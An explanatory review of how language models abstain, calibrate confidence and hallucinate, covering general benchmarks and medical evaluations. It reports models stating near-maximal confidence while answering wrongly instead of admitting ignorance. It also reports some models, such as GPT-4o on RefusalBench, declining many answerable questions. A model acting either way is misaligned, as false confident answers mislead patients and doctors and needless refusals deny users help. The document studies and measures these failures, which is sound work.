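### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence the questioner requires. This is the payoff rule that Terven and colleagues use for triage, with every score divided by $1-t$. The expected score of an answer becomes

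$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so answering still pays only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

| Required confidence $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. An equivalent version of the rule awards $t$ points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer.

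Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice in both school examinations and machine learning. Kalai and colleagues further propose that the model be told the penalty and that existing mainstream benchmarks adopt it. Otherwise, models that abstain sensibly will continue to score lower than their competitors on the tests that buyers look at.

They tested this incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%. When each wrong answer was penalised by 1 point, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.21 with the check. Developers who advertise accuracy rather than the penalised score therefore have a reason to leave the check out.

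When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it looks because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also concede a limit of their proposal. Real users rarely state how sure they want the model to be, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use.

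### What two benchmarks from 2025 found

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others are out of date, leave out a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers tested 20 models, and in the main comparison they didn't tell the models to watch for such questions. The proprietary models were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025.

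Abstention varied widely with the type of question. Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one dataset about things nobody knows, but on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. Model size made little difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at about the same rate.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They often invented missing information, and sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer improved their accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further.

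The last training stage of Tülu 3, another open model, rewards the model for answers that a program can verify as correct. A comparison of successive training stages found that this one reduced abstention. This is consistent with the argument that rewarding only right answers teaches a model to guess, but the evidence comes from a single training recipe.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested more than 30 models on answering questions from supplied documents. For each of two tests, they took 100 questions that strong models could answer and altered the question or the documents, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a fact the answer needed. Mild alterations left the question answerable, but after stronger ones the model was supposed to decline and give a code for the reason. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which date from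 2024 and the first half of 2025.

On single documents, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for it. On sets of several documents, it did so in 36.1% of cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 47.4%. Failures include declining for the wrong reason as well as answering. On the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it named the right defect only 54.1% of the time. It also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

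The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to these mistakes. In a version of the test that required a confidence figure, the lowest expected calibration error was 0.286, for Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave maximum confidence to more than 73% of their predictions, but their accuracy ranged from 40% to 69%. They were somewhat better calibrated when they declined to answer than when they answered.

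### Where the leading models stand now

Newer models know more, so they have fewer occasions to abstain. A few tests measure how often models abstain when they don't know the answer, by counting wrong answers and abstentions separately. One is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test of factual recall in six areas, including health, law and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

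Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43. Developers also publish such figures in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. On 100Q-Hard, a set of hard factual questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%.

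The published scores allow a rough calculation of how often each model gave a wrong answer when it did not give a right one.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Wrong, as a share of all not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | SimpleQA | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | SimpleQA | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
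| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard | 60% | 27% | 13% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience, previous version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Only rows with the same question set are directly comparable, and rounding could shift the last column by several points. Still, the best-scoring model of late 2026 gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it fails to get right. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, an earlier release, Claude Fable 5, also came first on net score but ranked 15th on how rarely it answered wrongly instead of admitting ignorance.

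By contrast, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the current test, at 4%. Hallucination rate is Artificial Analysis's name for the measure in the last column. A low rate alone does not make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, 8%, but it is a very small model that probably knows few of the answers and declines most questions.

The best of these models depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost 3 points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 instead of 67. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a required confidence of 90%, it would score about −29, less than a system that never answered. Gemini 4 gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions, so under that penalty it would beat Claude Fable 5.2 if it got as few as 15% right, and a leading model almost certainly gets more than that. This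 assumes that neither model would behave differently if told about the higher penalty. A hospital or law firm that needs 90% certainty shouldn't choose a model by its headline score.

Newer versions of a model don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

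### Does announcing the scoring rule change what models do?

If models guess because they respond as though wrong answers carry no penalty, stating the penalty should help, and it does help the strongest models somewhat. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule with each SimpleQA question, their four models abstained more as the required confidence rose, with one exception. They still answered too often at required confidences of 0.75 and 0.9, where every model scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

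Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a fuller prompt. It announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks for a stated confidence and adds five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. Under these payoffs, answering beats abstaining when $p - (1-p) > 0.4$, that is, when the chance of being right exceeds 70%. After each abstention the researchers asked the model for its best guess anyway, which showed whether it had been right to abstain. The results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, were:

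| Method | Coverage | Selective error rate | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% |
| I-CALM prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |
| Threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% |

With the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld most of its wrong answers and kept most of its right ones, but it still answered too often for the payoffs. The answers it gave were right 64.5% of the time and earned 0.29 points on average, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by abstaining. In the last row, the researchers ranked the answers by stated confidence and set a threshold that kept the same number as I-CALM. This threshold did slightly better than I-CALM on GPT-5 mini, but I-CALM did better on the other two models and, on average over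 all three, separated right from wrong answers more effectively.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow a required confidence level when deciding whether to abstain. The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. With a required confidence of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%.

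Raising the required confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 did little to increase abstention. With the extra line, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points, though the model was already abstaining on more than 90% of questions and had little room to abstain more. Without the line, it had plenty of room, but abstention fell by 5.5 points. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher requirement added at most 3.4 points. One of the 12 versions was also inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining at one requirement and then answering at a stricter one.

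A model might ignore the threshold because it cannot tell how likely it is to be right. To test this, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037, so they did not apply the threshold even when they were given the probability. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but the threshold still barely affected their decisions about their own answers.

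These models are small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the findings should not be generalized to leading models, which did respond to the threshold in the SimpleQA experiment. The findings do show that a model that abstains more after being given a rule is not necessarily following it.

### Does confidence decide when a model abstains?

A model that appears cautious may be using an internal estimate of its chance of being right, or it may be reacting to features of the prompt, and the evidence is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues (2026), cited by Moon, found that confidence predicted whether models abstained and, in one model, causally affected whether it did. Large models in those experiments also abstained more when told to require more confidence, but they departed from the thresholds they were given. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told that 10% confidence was enough to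 answer.

In the small models Moon tested, stated confidence was only weakly linked to abstention. The models answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. One reason is that they stated very high confidence on almost every question, so a threshold could do little to separate the questions. The results of comparisons with other measures of confidence varied with the model and the method of counting abstentions.

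A model's confidence can therefore influence whether it answers without determining the decision. This gives developers a reason to apply the threshold outside the model, using a confidence figure that has been checked against known answers, rather than ask the model to apply it. But when Moon set such a threshold using one collection of questions and applied it to another, the results were sometimes worse than never answering.

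### Abstention as an artefact of the prompt

Even without a scoring rule, the extra line in Moon's experiment raised average abstention from 4% to 54%. With the required confidence fixed at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A sentence that permitted abstention without mentioning a threshold produced 55%, and a request to keep the reply short produced 9%.

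Different models also react to the same wording by very different amounts, so a change of prompt can reverse their order. These are the rates for five of the open models at a required confidence of 0.75:

| Model | Abstained, rule alone | Abstained, with the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 16% | 40% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 25% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 80% |

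Qwen3-8B abstained least under the first prompt and second most under the other. Zong and colleagues found similar differences when they told models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With this instruction, the share of questions Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered fell from 99.9% to 70.4%, while Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%.

Comparing abstention rates across benchmarks is risky because the prompts differ. *AbstentionBench* mostly gives models a bare question, *RefusalBench* gives them a list of refusal codes, and the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues gives them an explicit option to abstain. GPT-4o was among the better models on *AbstentionBench* but still failed to abstain on many questions, while on *RefusalBench* it declined far too often. The questions also differ, so these two results don't show how much of the contrast comes from the model's judgement and how much from the list of codes.

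Measured abstention rates also depend on what counts as an abstention. *AbstentionBench* includes replies with caveats or partial answers, while Muhamed and colleagues count a reply only if it gives the right reason for abstaining. Moon graded one open reasoning model's replies in two ways. A model judge counted 20% of them as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%.

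Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because every model gets the same prompt and grader. The 24% drop after reasoning training comes from such a comparison, although its size might change if the prompt offered abstention as an option. Moon recommends that evaluations report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. Developers of medical or legal products need to take these measurements with the product's own prompt and repeat them whenever that prompt changes.

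## What has been measured in medicine?

Most measurements in medicine use examination questions. Each question has an answer key, so software can score thousands of replies without a doctor reading them. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of medical uses, from drafting notes to answering patients. Of these, 52 relied only on benchmarks or past records, 17 simulated a clinical workflow, and nine used a model in real clinical work. Tests of calibration and abstention also rely mostly on benchmarks, though two recent ones use real patients' records.

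### Stated confidence in 20 specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a large collection of Indian medical examination questions. They drew 100 at random from each of 20 specialties. Each model first explained its answer and chose an option. In a second prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

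The table gives averages over the specialties. The last column follows from the other two, because a model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy by more than the ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 94.6% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 97.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 93.8% |
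| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 98.4% |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on calibration because it was overconfident. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was almost 100%, although about one in ten of its answers was wrong. Its confidence scores would then have been almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

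Part of every ECE in the table is due to chance, because Boie and colleagues calculated it separately for each specialty from only 100 answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time and all its answers fall into one bin. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03$$

which produces an average gap of about 0.024 even though the model has no calibration error. The gap grows if the answers spread over several bins. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may therefore be better calibrated than their scores suggest, and the difference of 0.003 between them is too small to rank them. Some of the larger differences may come from how the models use the scale. The prompt was also slightly confusing, since it asked for a rating of "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain.

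Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. The six models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 on dermatology questions and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was also lowest and the models were overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may be better represented in the training data, or that answers in preventive medicine may be more open to dispute. They did not control for question difficulty, so the cause remains unclear. A hospital that tested a model only on a mixture of specialties could miss poor calibration in the specialty where it planned to use the model.

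### Token probability ranks answers better than stated confidence

A model's token probabilities can contain information that its stated confidence lacks. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They asked nine models for the letter of the right option and a confidence from 0 to 100, and recorded the token probability of the letter. They ran the main test in May and June 2024, so the models are old.

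The models usually stated their confidence in multiples of five, with medians ranging from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5. Confidence scores this similar cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. For each model, the researchers also found the token-probability cut-off that best separated the two groups.

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above the token cut-off | Right below it |
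|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 84% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 78% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Token probability outperformed stated confidence for every model. For GPT-4o, the published rates imply that a system answering only above the token cut-off would cover about 72% of the questions with an error rate of 2%. The best stated-confidence cut-off would cover about 62% with an error rate of 5%. Two thirds of the answers withheld under the token cut-off would have been right, so the lower error rate comes with many false abstentions. The researchers chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used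 to score them, so performance on new questions would probably be a little worse.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. GPT-4o scored 0.10 with stated confidence and 0.09 with token probability, which looks good beside Phi-3 Mini's 0.42 for stated confidence. However, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and a system that printed "89%" beside every answer would have scored

$$0.89 \times 0.11 \approx 0.098$$

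Measured by Brier score, GPT-4o's stated confidence was no better than giving the same confidence for every answer. Phi-3 Mini's stated confidence scored much worse than the 0.25 or so it would have got by always stating its accuracy of 56.5%. Even token probability gave Gemma 2 9B a Brier score of 0.35, when always stating its average accuracy would have scored no worse than 0.25. A developer can use these token probabilities to rank answers, but should recalibrate them before showing them to a doctor as percentages.

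Language also affects how well token probability ranks correct answers above wrong ones. On questions from mainland China's licensing examination, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Grimbly found a similar drop in African languages. Changes to the prompt mattered less. Telling the models that they were medical experts made little difference, while three worked examples gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B small gains.

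Many developers cannot use this method because some providers do not disclose token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini as a result. Another difficulty is that models that reason at length before answering may settle on an answer during the reasoning, so the probability of the final letter may not reflect earlier uncertainty.

### Calibration by specialty and type of question

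Testoni and Calixto measured how much repeated answers differed, which doesn't require token probabilities. They covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and five less common ones, such as occupational therapy. They sorted the questions into types, including diagnosis, treatment and procedures. The table shows the overall results for all ten open models, with a high degree of randomness allowed in the answers.

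| Model | Kind | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Reasoning | 83.7% | 0.081 | 0.090 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | General | 78.4% | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.873 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General | 77.4% | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.858 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Reasoning | 76.7% | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.898 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Specialist | 69.9% | 0.093 | 0.140 | 0.856 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | Specialist | 66.6% | 0.030 | 0.169 | 0.781 |
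| Mixtral-8x7B | General | 60.2% | 0.040 | 0.225 | 0.708 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 58.3% | 0.048 | 0.176 | 0.806 |
| Mistral-7B | General | 47.4% | 0.078 | 0.293 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 42.2% | 0.101 | 0.153 | 0.868 |

Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had the lowest ECE of all ten models, but five of the others were more accurate and seven had a higher AUROC. It was more accurate and better calibrated than Llama-3.1-8B, but slightly worse on discrimination. The larger specialist, OpenBioLLM-70B, did worse than Llama-3.1-70B on all four measures. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of medical fine-tuning, because the specialist models build on an earlier version of Llama. DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate and better calibrated in the main experiments, where the researchers allowed less randomness, so its row understates its performance.

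The models' ranking changed with the type of question. OpenBioLLM-70B was the only model to exceed 70% accuracy on procedures and operations, at 71.5%, but its confidence scores were the worst calibrated and the least useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was right on about 89% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B on about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. The statistical evidence for that difference in calibration is borderline, and each common specialty had only 145 questions.

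The most worrying result was in speech-language pathology, where every open model scored between 27% and 35% on four-option questions, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4.1, tested separately, scored 31%, and its AUROC was 0.50, so disagreement among its answers did not help predict its errors. The questions or the answer key may be partly to blame, since ten open models of different sizes and GPT-4.1 all did poorly. But if the key is sound, the measure of confidence failed in the specialty where users most needed it.

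Testoni and Calixto tried a faster alternative to repeated sampling. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of the word "Wait" in the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B write before they answer. They then used 40% of the test questions to fit a simple formula that predicted from these counts whether the answer was right.

On the common specialties, the formula did almost as well as using ten repeated answers. Longer reasoning was associated with a lower chance of a correct answer. On the less common specialties, the formula still worked for DeepSeek-R1-70B but helped little with s1.1-32B. The formula requires the full reasoning text, which OpenAI did not provide for its models in the study.

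### When two metrics favour different models

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on the records of 200 real patients, each with one of four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. The models received the patient's history, the clinical findings and a photograph, but not the biopsy and antibody results that had confirmed the diagnosis. They had to give each disease a probability and separately rate their confidence as low, moderate or high.

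Claude was right in 92% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Claude also had the better average Brier score over the four diseases, at 0.047 against 0.056, although this difference could be due to chance. However, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) was about three times Gemini's, at 0.251 against 0.083, so the two measures favour different models.

Claude's high expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.251 came mainly from underconfidence. Only 8% of its diagnoses were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.08 of that error. The ratings of low, moderate and high confidence show the same pattern.

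| Confidence | Claude: cases | Claude: right | Gemini: cases | Gemini: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 22.2% | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 97.9% | 72 | 72.2% |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 100% | 128 | 93.8% |

For triage, Claude's ratings were much more useful. A specialist who reviewed only its 18 low-confidence cases would have caught 14 of its 16 errors. With Gemini, the specialist would have had to review 72 cases to catch 20 of 28 errors, and would have missed the other eight because Gemini rated them with high confidence. The AUROC calculated from these counts is 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. Gemini's percentages were closer to its actual accuracy, so they would better suit a doctor who reads them as probabilities. Claude's could lead that doctor to order tests to confirm diagnoses that were almost certainly right, though recalibration on known cases could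 correct much of this.

The results may not hold in a clinic. Each of the four diseases made up a quarter of the cases, and the models had only those four to choose from. Linear IgA bullous dermatosis, the disease they missed most often, is probably rarer in practice. When Abou-Bakr and colleagues reduced its share to 5% in a recalculation, accuracy rose to about 97% for Claude and 94% for Gemini, and the difference between them could then be due to chance.

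Checking diagnoses with a second model would also have been a poor safeguard in the hardest cases. Both models misdiagnosed the same 12 patients, who had linear IgA bullous dermatosis, with mucous membrane pemphigoid, so a clinic that accepted any diagnosis the two models agreed on would have accepted all 12 errors.

### Does an option to abstain reveal what a model knows?

Neither model in the oral-disease study could decline to choose a diagnosis. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, introduced MedAbstain, a test that adds this possibility to medical examination questions. It uses about 1,000 questions from MedQA, which draws on licensing examinations, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions:

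- the original question;
- the original question with an extra option to abstain;
- the question without a key fact, and with no option to abstain;
- the question without the key fact, but with the option to abstain.

GPT-4.1 mini chose which fact to remove. In an invented example, it might remove the sentence reporting a positive pregnancy test from a question about a woman with abdominal pain. A cautious doctor would then ask for the missing result before choosing a treatment.

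Machcha and colleagues conclude that offering an option to abstain increases uncertainty and abstention much more than removing the fact. The comparison partly guarantees this result, because a model's abstention rate must be zero when it has no abstention option to select.

The measure of uncertainty has a similar problem. The researchers used conformal prediction to build a shortlist of plausible options for each question, and counted a longer shortlist as greater uncertainty. Adding an option can lengthen the shortlist even if nothing else changes. When GPT-4o mini had to reason step by step on MedQA, its shortlists included every option both before and after one was added, so their average length grew from five to six. Some other models' shortlists grew by more than one option, so the added option does not explain the whole effect.

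A fairer comparison keeps the option to abstain and removes only the fact. The table shows results on MedQA without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The fourth column gives the model's accuracy on the questions it answered, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Abstained, option added | Accuracy of remaining answers | Abstained, option added and fact removed |
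|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26% | 41% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 38% | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 22% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 13% | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 8% | 57% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71% | 3% | 71% | 4% |
| Phi-4 | 69% | 1% | 68% | 3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53% | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Removing the fact increased abstention in most of the models that used the option, but only by 5 to 11 percentage points in the larger Qwen models. The abstention rate of MedGemma-4B, a specialist medical model, never exceeded 1.4% in the study.

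If the models abstained when they were likely to be wrong, their remaining answers should have been clearly more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 54% to 62%, which suggests that it had some ability to choose which questions to skip. Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was 48%, the same as before, so it would have done as well by skipping questions at random. These figures are approximate, because adding an option to abstain can also change a model's answers to the questions it does not skip.

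The prompt had a large effect too. When Machcha and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step, its abstention rate on the same complete questions rose from 38% to 60%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on questions with a missing fact from 13% to 29%. This increase is hard to interpret because abstaining was the right answer in about a quarter of the questions from which the researchers drew the examples, so the model may have copied the pattern.

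The GPT models' failure to abstain should also be interpreted cautiously. The prompt stated that one option was correct and asked for their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstention. With step-by-step reasoning, some figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are identical to four decimal places whether or not the question includes the key fact. This is very unlikely by chance, so the published tables may contain an error. The study also excluded OpenAI's reasoning models, which do not provide the probabilities it needed, so its results do not cover the company's best models.

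Human annotators checked a sample of 49 questions with a missing fact and judged that a doctor would abstain on 38. The Qwen models they examined abstained on seven questions, including five of the 38, leaving 33 failed abstentions. Machcha and colleagues report that 71% of the models' abstentions were appropriate and infer that unnecessary abstention was rare. Yet abstention was appropriate for 78% of the sample, so a model that abstained at random would be expected to do slightly better. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the models did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that the models recognised which questions lacked an essential fact.

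Without an option to abstain, GPT-4.1 still chose the right answer to 69% of the questions from which the key fact had been removed, compared with 82% of the originals. The model should therefore have answered most of the altered questions if the standard is whether its answer would have been wrong, but declined most of them if the standard is whether a doctor would have wanted more information. The second standard is closer to clinical work, where a doctor can ask the patient or order a test and does not have a list that is certain to contain the right answer.

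MedAbstain therefore gives little reason to treat a selected abstention option as a sign that a model knows its limits.

### Do medical citations support the answers?

Doctors can also use citations to check an answer. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, some doctors said that checking the references reassured them about the quality of an answer. One Dutch physician used the search assistant Perplexity because it listed its sources. Checking only that a source exists and looks reputable does not justify this reassurance.

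The SourceCheckup system tested whether the sources that models cited in medical answers supported the statements in those answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that some answers with valid links were not fully supported by the cited sources, even when the model used retrieval.

Full support is a demanding standard for a long answer. Suppose an answer contains ten statements and each has an independent 95% chance of having support. The chance that all ten have it is

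$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so about 40% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported statement. A low share of fully supported answers can therefore coexist with a high share of supported statements. A doctor needs to know both, because the one unsupported statement might be the dose.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method that checks an answer one claim at a time. It starts from the premise that retrieval improves medical answers but does not remove all false statements, and that readers of a complex answer often cannot trace each fact to its source. Checking each claim separately makes an error easier to find than judging the answer as a whole.

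Tests of models without retrieval measure a different problem, because the model has to recall its references from training. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined such references in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and related conditions. It used one form of prompt on ten topics chosen by one expert. Fabrication varied by topic, but ten topics are too few to establish why. The results describe what happens when a doctor asks a chatbot to give references without looking them up, and they do not measure the error rate of a clinical search tool that retrieves its sources.

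Medical citation tests also need to check whether a source is adequate for the user's situation, which general tests often omit. *When fluency outpaces provenance* addresses this question in terms of the source's study design, age, population and institutional authority. A trial in adults may fully support the sentence that cites it, yet be a poor basis for treating a child. A test of a clinical search tool should therefore include doctors who can judge whether the evidence fits the patient.

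### What real records add to examination questions

An examination question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, leaves out most irrelevant ones and has one correct option. A patient's record may be missing necessary facts, include many irrelevant ones and support more than one answer. The person asking may also want an explanation, which can be partly right or omit something important. Examination scores are therefore best used to compare models or methods of measuring confidence, not to predict the error rate in a hospital.

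In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question from the report and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Each model answered every question twice, once with the patient's age, gender, race and insurance and once without, which produced 12,000 answers.

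The models gave accurate and complete answers to 98% of patients' questions about the meaning of a term, but to 82% of their questions about how certain a diagnosis was. An overall score would not show this difference, and patients may care most about the second kind of question.

The models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with the quality of their answers. Of 146 answers with a clinically significant error, 129 (88%) had a stated confidence of at least 8. But the models gave high scores to nearly all their answers, so this figure does not show that they were especially confident when they were wrong. The published rates imply that GPT-4o mini gave at least 8 to about 99% of its answers.

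Low scores were rare but more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only about 3% of its answers below 8, and those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Sending them to a radiologist would have caught more than a third of the serious errors for little work. Grok gave high scores to all seven of its serious errors, so the same rule would have caught none of them. Shin and colleagues are right that high confidence does not make an answer safe, but their results do not rule out using low scores to choose answers for review.

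Adding personal details to the prompt increased the odds of an inadequate answer by 11%, although the uncertainty range extends down to almost no effect. A standard examination question might not reveal this weakness. In one case, the patient was 87 years old and the report did not confirm a rib fracture. When the prompt included the age, the model told the patient about a fracture anyway and gave advice on managing it. A fracture is more plausible at that age, but the model should have followed the report.

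A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, so the results also depend on its reliability. It agreed with the final decision of a panel of radiologists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200 answers. The panel read the judge's reasons before settling disagreements, which could have inflated this figure. But agreement with the individual radiologists, who graded without seeing those reasons, was almost as high, at 89–90%. The judge gave full marks to only two answers in the sample that the panel considered seriously wrong.

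Even this study did not involve patients making decisions. GPT-4o created the questions by filling in templates, all the reports came from one hospital, and the models are now old. A hospital would still need to test its own system on its own records and repeat the test when the provider changes the model. Only nine of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed described monitoring after deployment.

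## What has been measured in law?

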